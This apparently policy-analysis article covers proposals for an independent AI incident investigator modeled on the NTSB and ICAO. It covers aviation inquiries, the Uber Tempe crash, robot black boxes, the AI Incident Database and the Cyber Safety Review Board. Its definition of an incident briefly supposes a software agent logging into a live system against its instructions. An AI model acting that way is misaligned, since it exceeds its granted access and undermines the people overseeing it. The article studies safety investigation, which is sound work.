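# Proposals for an international body to investigate AI incidents

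## How accident investigation works in aviation

An AI incident investigator is a proposed public body that would find out why serious failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems happened. It would be independent of the companies that build the systems and the agencies that regulate those companies. Researchers and policy groups have proposed versions of the idea since 2016, some for one country and some for the whole world, using air crash investigation as their model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency of about 400 people, investigates air crashes, but it cannot order an airline or a regulator to change anything. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for these investigations but does not normally investigate crashes.

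Aviation and AI policy define "incident" differently. In AI policy, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it, though definitions vary and some count only events in which harm occurred. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose an engineer mistakenly gives a software agent the password to a live system. If a colleague revokes the password before the agent logs in, that is a near miss. If the agent logs in against its instructions, that is an incident even if nothing breaks. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affected safety or could have. Two airliners passing too close together therefore count as an incident.

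Incident reporting means telling an authority, or recording in a shared database, that an incident happened. A safety investigation looks for the causes of an incident to prevent another one, and does not assign blame or liability. If a law requires reporting but does not provide for investigation, the authority learns only what the company chose to write down and has no means of finding out why the incident happened. Regulation and prosecution are separate from both, and in American aviation different agencies handle them.

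| Activity | Purpose | Who does it in US aviation | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | To let an authority know that something happened | Aircraft operators, who notify the NTSB | A record, and sometimes an investigation |
| Safety investigation | To find the causes and prevent a repeat | The NTSB | A finding of probable cause, and recommendations |
| Regulation | To set and enforce safety requirements | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Binding rules, certificates, civil penalties |
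| Prosecution | To establish and punish crimes | The FBI and federal prosecutors | Criminal penalties |

### One investigation, from notification to report

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB must investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, and must let the military take part if a military aircraft was also involved. By contrast, the board chooses which road crashes to investigate, and it has investigated several involving partly automated cars.

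The NTSB divides its work into notification, fact gathering, analysis, the final report and advocacy for its recommendations (*The Investigative Process*). An investigator-in-charge runs the inquiry. According to the NTSB's description of its "Go Team", each agency investigator under that person leads a working group in one specialty, and the flight recorder groups meet at headquarters. One of the five board members travels with the team to a major accident and serves as its public spokesperson, according to NTSB guidance (2024). The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a large inquiry can involve more than 100 technical specialists. In Washington, the team had pulled the helicopter from the Potomac River by February 6.

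The U.S. Code allows investigators who show credentials and a written notice to enter the property where the accident happened or the wreckage lies and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". They may inspect any related record, process or facility. The board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who does the testing and who watches. In 2024 Congress also gave the board the power to require manufacturers, their suppliers and their parent companies to hand over recorded data, the information needed to read it, and the design specifications the board needs to run its own simulations of the accident. This power matters for anyone considering a similar model for software.

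The board can subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the United States. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over evidence. If someone refuses, the board can sue in a federal district court, and under the U.S. Code the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed civil aircraft risks up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Code caps civil fines at $1,000 for each day of a violation. A large manufacturer would hardly notice such a fine, so the courts' powers put more pressure on it to comply.

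The board's aviation investigations also take priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, determines that an accident may have been an intentional crime. In that case the FBI takes the lead, but the board can continue its own investigation.

The NTSB can issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. In March 2025, less than two months after the collision, the board decided that the design of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk, and issued urgent recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That summer the board questioned witnesses in public for 33 hours over three days. Its staff then analyzed the evidence and drafted a report. The board's members, who filled only four of its five seats for much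 of this period, have the final say and vote on the text, the recommendations and the "probable cause". They voted at a public meeting in January 2026, about a year after the collision. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. When a report takes longer than two years, the board must explain the delay to two committees of Congress and update them every 90 days.

In this case, the board blamed systemic failures at the FAA, according to the Reuters report *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026). The agency had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguard to separate them from airplanes, and had failed to review its data and act on advice to move the helicopters away. The board reached this finding through root cause analysis, which traces an event past its immediate trigger to the design, training or management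 decisions that made it possible. An inquiry that stopped at the trigger would have recorded the collision but left the helicopter route unchanged.

### Separation from the regulator and from the courts

The FAA, which was heavily criticized in that inquiry, is part of the Department of Transportation. It regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control, so if it had led the investigation, it would have been examining its own routes and neglect.

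The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) recounts that the board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and became independent of it under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The NTSB says it was separated because it must often investigate the part that an agency of the department played in an accident. The Secretary of Transportation may take part in an aviation inquiry where the department's duties require it, but not in deciding the cause. To protect the board's independence further, the 2011 edition of the U.S. Code has it send its budget requests and testimony to Congress at the same time as to the White House, and no other agency may require prior approval of them.

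US law also separates NTSB investigations from lawsuits. Federal regulations describe the investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no opposing sides, which do not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. By statute, nobody may use any part of a board report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The usual argument for this bar is that manufacturers would tell investigators little if they expected the report to be used against them in court.

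The statute's bar creates only a limited safe harbor, a rule that shields those who cooperate from some legal consequences but not others. Victims can still sue, and their lawyers can read the published report and look for the same facts by other means. NTSB regulations also distinguish investigators' factual reports from the board's own report, which contains its finding of cause, and litigants argue over which material belongs in which. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a party argued that factual information from an inquiry was admissible. The court struck the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

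### Recommendations that bind nobody

The NTSB has no power to regulate or enforce. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and may adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a proposed timetable for whatever the Secretary adopts and reasons for whatever the Secretary refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply. For recommendations about airline operations, the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to report every year to Congress and the board on any that are unfinished or newly refused, and to explain any missed deadline.

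The Washington collision tested this arrangement under about as favorable conditions as it will ever get. It was the deadliest American air disaster in more than two decades, it happened in the capital, and the finding of cause named the regulator. Yet on September 14, 2026, the NTSB announced that the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations were "unacceptable", a label it uses when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not deal with the concern, or takes too long. The sharpest dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows a pilot the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. The FAA had not agreed to make it mandatory, although the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

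The figure of 11 in 33 calls for some caution because it is the board's own assessment of the FAA's work. Shepardson also reported that the FAA had completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing routes in six major ones, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. The FAA's administrator told Reuters in July that the agency could proceed on ADS-B In by itself but would prefer direction from Congress, which had not provided any. The Senate had unanimously passed one bill, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House had passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10. In mid-September, Homendy and some of the victims' families were still asking for a law.

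There is a good reason not to give the board the power to issue orders. If it wrote the rules, it would have to judge after the next crash whether they had contributed, which is the conflict that Congress removed in 1974. The board must therefore rely on persuasion. The NTSB counts 15,682 recommendations over its history and credits its reputation for the many that became standard equipment or practice. Reputation works best when a regulator is receptive and has the power to act. The Secretary's quick action in March 2025 is an example. Without such a regulator, an investigator modeled on the NTSB would depend on companies to adopt its recommendations voluntarily.

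### The party system and its weakness

The NTSB does not employ enough engineers to understand every engine, cockpit and control system in service, so it brings in outside experts through its party system. The board names companies, unions and agencies as parties to an investigation, and their experts join its working groups. After an air accident, the parties usually include the FAA, the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the manufacturers of the airframe and engines. These experts therefore help collect evidence that may embarrass their own employers.

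Several rules limit the conflict of interest. NTSB staff lead every group. Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which acknowledges that the employer must follow the agency's direction and can lose its party status for prejudicing the inquiry. The parties help only with the facts and are excluded from the analysis, according to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction. They may still submit written proposals on the findings, probable cause and recommendations.

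These arrangements are of little help if a party fails to mention relevant information. TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators came to focus on fuel vapor in the center wing tank and heat from the air conditioning units beneath it. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied heating in the same tank on a military version of the 747 for the Air Force in 1980. The NTSB did not receive that study until 1999, about three years into the investigation. Whether or not anyone withheld it deliberately, investigators can demand a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and under the party system they rely on the manufacturer to tell them.

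*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review by the research organization RAND, recognized that the parties have conflicts of interest but also hold knowledge the NTSB cannot get elsewhere. It recommended that the agency strengthen the party process rather than scrap it, modernize its methods and manage its resources better. Journalists have since raised the same concern about conflicts of interest. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questioned the independence of an agency with fewer than 100 aviation investigators for more than 1,200 events a year. The party system seems to persist because the alternative is a much larger agency, with specialists who match the manufacturers' own. The problem would probably be worse in AI, where only a handful of companies understand the product and the design changes every few months.

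### Staff, money and the people in charge

The NTSB had 416 employees on September 30, 2025, down from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year. The President requested $187 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, including a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters, which leaves about $145 million for annual running costs. In 2025 the agency adopted 1,436 investigative reports across all modes of transportation and issued 131 new safety recommendations, but its staff traveled to only 242 domestic investigations. Most of its cases are small, and inquiries as large as the one into the Washington collision are rare and expensive.

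The US National Transportation Safety Board has five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have technical or professional standing in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors. The President may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". For decades people understood these to be the only grounds for removal, so that a President could not dismiss a member for an unwelcome finding.

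This limit on removal may no longer have much force. The White House removed Alvin Brown from the board in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). It said it fired Inman for misconduct (Transport Topics, *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*). Such dismissals from independent agencies were extremely unusual before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust regulator. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). The commission's statute listed the same three grounds for removal as the NTSB's.

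Arguably, the NTSB is different because it writes no safety rules and punishes no one. The majority opinion left a little room for this argument by conceding that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). But the courts have not so far protected the NTSB's members from removal. Moore reported in the conservative outlet RedState on November 2, 2026 that a federal judge had upheld Brown's removal (*Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*).

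The NTSB is also vulnerable to vacancies because it needs three members for a quorum. In August 2026, its vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on October 2, which would leave exactly three members unless a new one joined first. If one of those three left, the board could not adopt a report. The NTSB is still separate from the regulator, but its separation from the White House looks much weaker than the statute suggests. A new American investigator created under the same statutory language would have the same weakness.

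### What ICAO does, and two meanings of "ICAO-style"

Because aircraft cross borders, a crash may involve a dozen countries. ICAO addresses this in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that underlies international civil aviation. The annex dates from 1951, and a specialist panel at ICAO now develops changes to it. It sets out which state investigates and who else may take part. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and the annex expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability.

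Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happens must investigate it, but may delegate the investigation to another state. If the aircraft came down in international waters, the state that registered it must investigate. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage, see the relevant documents and comment on the draft report. The investigating state should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. Each state must keep its accident investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator.

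The manufacturer's home country can take part in an investigation led by another country, but does not control it. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopian authorities led the inquiry and the NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. The NTSB disagreed with part of the final report and published its objections, but it could not overrule the Ethiopian authorities. The agency supports over 450 new foreign investigations a year in this role.

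ICAO does not normally investigate accidents itself. It writes the standards and audits whether states meet them. A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard may opt out by notifying ICAO of the difference. ICAO has run its own fact-finding inquiries in a few politically charged cases, such as after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight in 2021.

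A proposal for an "ICAO-style" body for AI could mean either of two institutions. Like ICAO, the first would set international rules and leave investigations to national authorities. Its rules would define what counts as an AI incident and specify which country investigates and who may take part. The second would investigate incidents itself, sending its own staff to a company or data center to collect evidence and publishing a finding of cause.

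An international body that sets rules for investigations would need governments to agree on a text, and it would need national investigators to follow it. Some national investigators already existed in aviation before Annex 13, but there are none for AI. An international body that investigates incidents itself could work without national investigators, but states would have to let foreign officials examine commercially and militarily sensitive systems on their territory. That is considerably more than they have conceded to ICAO for airplanes.

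## The first proposals for algorithms and robots, 2016 to 2022

In November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who specializes in user interfaces, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. He argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms needed independent oversight.

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman (2017) described oversight at three points in a system's life. Planning oversight comes before anyone uses the system. Like a zoning board, outsiders examine the plan while its owner can still change it. Continuous monitoring takes place while the system runs, and his example was the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Retrospective analysis follows a failure, and his example was the NTSB. In an interview for Science Friday's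 *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, he added that anyone should be able to read the retrospective reviews and their recommendations.

Shneiderman was vaguer about the board's powers. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review programs and disclose how they work, as well as investigate failures and inform the public about them. His lecture slides also list the power to issue subpoenas and enforce recommendations, with no detail on what the board could demand or from whom. Enforcing recommendations would go well beyond the NTSB's powers and bring back the conflict between regulating and investigating that Congress removed in 1974. Shneiderman wanted one board to do at least two of the jobs that zoning boards, the Federal Reserve and the NTSB do separately.

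Shneiderman was open to alternatives to a new agency. In 2019 he suggested that the board might be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who join other agencies' investigations, GeekWire reported. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he asked whether existing regulators, accounting firms or insurers could do the work instead. He was more definite about records, and wanted "a flight data recorder for every algorithm". A later paper he co-wrote called for audit trails detailed enough to support a forensic analysis of a failure, according to the University of Maryland's summary, *Making AI safe with independent audits*.

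### The NTSB investigates automated driving

The NTSB had begun investigating automated driving before Shneiderman's article appeared. In May 2016 a Tesla with partly automated steering and speed control hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and in January 2018 another Tesla crashed in Culver City, California. In both cases the board listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause. After the Williston crash, the board asked manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention.

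Those cars needed constant supervision. Uber was testing a car in Tempe, Arizona, whose software was supposed to do all the driving on a mapped route, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the modified Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

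| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
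| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a presumed goal, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the software changed the woman's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it assumed they would stay where they were.

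Uber had also programmed the software to delay braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless maneuvers. The software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. Afterward, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. In Tempe it was too late to prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

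She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but her account did not match the tablet's data. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved the woman, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation is weak evidence by itself, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, ran a physical test with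 a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided it or slowed significantly.

### From the software to the company

The investigators also examined how Uber ran its tests. The division responsible had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, but its software did not account for them. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but the division rarely reviewed the video. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones.

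The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The researcher M. C. Elish, writing about automation in general, calls operators "moral crumple zones" when they absorb the blame for failures they did not fully control. The same objection can be made to the board's ranking, and the NTSB's own evidence gives it some support. The board cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

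All six recommendations nevertheless went to institutions. The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary, from every company testing such cars, and to evaluate the results. It asked Arizona to require an application before testing and to have experts review it. It asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks. The NTSB (2019) sent its letter to NHTSA on December 11 and asked for an answer within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6.

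Uber had already made many changes by then. Investigators discussed safety problems with the company during the inquiry, and Uber commissioned its own reviews. When it resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the board adopted its report, it had put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reran the crash in simulation with newer software, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

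### Why the NTSB could investigate, and what lay beyond it

The NTSB needed no new law to investigate the Tempe crash because it already had authority over road crashes. The crash was also a single event with a known time and place, so investigators could return to the road at night and test what a driver would have seen. The dashboard video made the road look much darker than it was, and someone judging from the video alone might have concluded that no driver could have avoided the woman.

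The recorded data mattered most, and Uber supplied most of it. Uber was a party to the investigation, as were Volvo and Arizona's transportation department. Investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders. They could not check the classifications this way, because Volvo's detection system had been off. They therefore had to rely on Uber, the company under investigation, to report the crucial part of the timeline honestly and competently.

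The NTSB also explained the software's rules better than its perception. It showed precisely why a change of label led to a bad prediction, but was less clear about why the software never labeled the woman a pedestrian. One passage of its report attributes this to a design that ignored jaywalkers. Another indicates that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there, and adds that identifying objects is hard for any such system. Root cause analysis of a trained model would have to go further and examine its training data and how its developers tested it.

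The NTSB's authority was also limited to transportation. If similar software had wrongly rejected loan applicants or led police to arrest the wrong person, the NTSB could not have investigated. Shneiderman's proposed board was meant to cover those failures too.

### A data recorder for robots

Robots in homes and hospitals also fell outside the NTSB's work. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to investigate accidents involving such robots. The researchers wanted every robot to carry an "ethical black box", so called because it would be "unethical not to have one". It would continuously record timestamped data on what the robot sensed, the commands sent to its motors, its speech, its position, its battery level and its network connection. It would also log the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. Like an aircraft's recorder, it would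 overwrite old data to save space.

The researchers illustrated the recorder's use with a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls from a chair while reaching for a cupboard, and her care robot does not call for help. A neighbor finds her on the floor. Investigators photograph the apartment and interview Rose, the neighbor, a paramedic and the cleaner. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors, and that its own sensors were producing errors. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose had apparently not understood the problem. The cleaner's interview reveals something the recorder alone could not. On the retirement complex's instructions, she had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which probably caused the sensor errors.

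The team then uses "why-because analysis", drawing a graph of causes backward from the accident. One event counts as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The graph separates Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, from the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because it also sent its signal through the faulty hub. The team's first recommendation is therefore a backup connection for the robot, its second is that the robot should report a lost connection to an engineer rather than to Rose, and its fifth is a daily reminder about the bracelet.

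Winfield and his colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, so their example demonstrates the method but cannot show that a recorder would capture enough in a real home. To find out, they planned to stage three accidents with real robots, involving a care robot, a toy or educational robot, and an automated vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. Even if the trial succeeded, a log of an AI system's decisions would not explain them. Uber's data listed every label its software gave the woman in Tempe, but the reason for those labels remained unclear.

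For real accidents, Winfield and colleagues recommended a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and human-robot interaction, a manager from the accident site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. This resembles the NTSB's party system and depends on the manufacturer in the same way. But nobody was responsible for assembling such a team. The researchers doubted that Britain's care home and workplace regulators had the expertise, and thought the regulators would need to create robot investigation branches. They thought recording every robot accident and near miss was even more urgent, because basic statistics were missing. One US government agency's website listed 29 fatal robot accidents since 1984, while another agency had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015.

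### Cataloguing many incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, opened in November 2020. McGregor (2020) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organization of technology companies and nonprofits. It began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, grouped by incident. McGregor modeled it partly on aviation's accident records and partly on the numbered public list of known software security flaws. He wanted developers to check it before releasing a product. A company planning automatic translation, for instance, could find the case of a man who was arrested because a social network had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

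Arnold and Toner (2021) made a policy case for this kind of collection in *AI Accidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They divided failures into three types. A system may malfunction on unfamiliar inputs (robustness), pursue something subtly different from what its designers wanted (specification), or operate without adequate monitoring and control (assurance). Their first recommendation was that governments work with companies to share information about accidents and near misses. Arnold also helped write the database's first criteria for what counts as an incident.

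One of their hypothetical cases shows a harm that a crash-style inquiry could miss. Millions of people use a phone app to check for skin cancer, but it performs badly on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. Nobody notices until several years later, when researchers see a rise in late-stage diagnoses among Black patients. No single diagnosis would have prompted an investigation, because a missed cancer can happen for many reasons and the pattern appears only when someone counts many cases.

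By 2022 the database held over 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, and its editors were struggling to decide what belonged in it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defined an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. It proposed a separate category, "issues", for harms that had not yet occurred or been discovered. The editors had held back at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians because none described a known misidentification. The paper also proposed recording further events with the same system, causes and type of harm as "variants" of an existing incident, so that a chatbot producing thousands of similar failures would not overwhelm the staff.

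Editors must know an incident's causes to apply the last category, but they work mostly from press reports. Aviation records, by contrast, contain flight data and the conclusions of expert investigators. A journalist can usually establish that a system did harm and who suffered it, but seldom has access to logs, earlier test results or internal decisions. In the Tempe case, the NTSB learned about the software's lost tracking history and the one-second pause from data that Uber provided. Without that data, an editor could not tell whether a second collision with a pedestrian had the same cause or merely looked similar.

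The number of reports does not show how often incidents happen either. McGregor treated it as a measure of public interest, and expected the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which had 18 reports at first, to eventually attract thousands. Failures that companies notice and fix privately may never reach the press. McGregor also had the project leave analysis to outside contributors rather than offer its own account of each incident, because the Partnership's members disagreed too much to endorse one.

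## The US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest thing to a real trial of an NTSB for software. From February 2022 to January 2025, it examined major hacks and software flaws for the US government and published its findings. It completed three reviews before the Trump administration dismissed its members.

### The design problems people foresaw

*The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity?* (Beyer, Birnbaum and Zech, 2018) compared six proposals for a computer safety board modeled on the NTSB, the earliest from 2012. One, a 2014 report sponsored by the National Science Foundation, called for investigators who would work separately from law enforcement and emergency response teams, study each incident in depth and publish an account of it. The report warned that the board would need ways to find the right experts for each case, obtain data, fit in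 with existing response teams and standardize its terms.

Rosenzweig described the difficulties in more detail in *The NTSB as a Model for Cybersecurity*, a May 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank. He cited a count of more than 53,000 security incidents and 2,200 breaches in a year, so Congress would have to set a threshold for investigation, perhaps based on the number of victims or the money lost. He accepted that any threshold would be arbitrary. Because a break-in often leaves less conclusive evidence than a crash, he expected that the board would sometimes fail to find a cause. Hackers could also read the board's recommendations and adapt to them. He thought companies would need stronger protection from lawsuits than airlines get, because investigators would depend more on their cooperation.

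Beyer and her colleagues also worried that the board might not be objective, because the US government conducts surveillance and develops cyberweapons and so has its own interests in how hacks happen. They advised keeping the board as far as possible from the military and the intelligence agencies.

### A board without a statute

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up that September under his order and a general power in the Homeland Security Act, according to DHS's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023). The board had no statute of its own and could only advise.

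In January 2024, the board had 15 members from federal agencies and private companies, all of whom had other jobs. Its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior DHS official. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks, managed and funded it. The board had support staff but no permanent investigators like the NTSB's, and it could not subpoena witnesses or documents.

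The board also could not choose its own cases. Only the President, the Secretary of Homeland Security or CISA's director could assign one, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a campaign discovered in December 2020 in which hackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier, but the board never reviewed it.

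The members from industry brought obvious conflicts of interest. They served in a personal capacity and, according to CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024), had to file extensive financial disclosures. Members had to sit out any review in which they might have a conflict, such as one examining their employer's products or a competitor's. Career DHS officials decided when a member had to do so.

These rules did not satisfy the board's critics. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing where three outside experts disagreed about who should sit on it. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, said that an NTSB built the same way would have the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive investigating crashes. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said that some of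 his member companies valued security firms' view of hackers' activity around the world, while others feared that competitors on the board would be biased. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that people with no possible conflict of interest would know too little about the systems to be useful. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to sit out a case.

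Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, later raised a more practical objection in MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, arguing that a hacked company might not volunteer information to a board made up of its competitors.

The conflicts also weakened the case for subpoena power, which DHS asked Congress to grant. Wheeler thought an investigator should have that power, but not this board. Companies might see a subpoena from industry members as an attempt to harm a competitor, or one from officials as a way to regulate them indirectly. She wanted Congress to fund an independent agency with full-time investigators first.

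### Log4j and Lapsus$

Log4j is free software that programmers around the world build into their products to record what a program does. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take control of computers remotely. The board reported on the flaw in July 2022 and warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer.

The second review, published in August 2023, made ten recommendations after examining Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorted well-known companies and government agencies. One problem it covered was SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to transfer a victim's number and then receives the victim's login codes. A Federal Communications Commission task force cited the report when it warned mobile carriers about this fraud.

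In September 2023, a month after the report came out, hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM. CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) presents those attacks as evidence that the board's advice was timely. The attacks illustrate at least as well that advice does not protect anyone until companies act on it, although a month gave them very little time.

The witnesses at the Senate hearing were not very impressed by either review. Wheeler summarized the recommendations as installing security updates and using better multifactor authentication, which people in her field already knew. She wanted the board to show where an organization's processes had failed at each step. Miller said the Lapsus$ report strayed into other groups' activities and repeated existing recommendations. Herr thought many other bodies could study trends and criminal groups, and the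 board should stick to specific incidents. I think the choice of subjects explains much of this criticism. The NTSB's investigation in Tempe concerned one crash and one company's software, whereas the Log4j flaw affected a vast number of products and Lapsus$ attacked many organizations.

### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

The third review was much closer to a crash investigation. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. DHS assigned the case to the board in August 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) came out the following April.

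When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that gives the person access to a mailbox. Microsoft signs each token with a secret cryptographic key to show that it is genuine. The hackers had obtained a 2016 signing key, so they could forge tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government accounts too, so the hackers could get into essentially any account on the service.

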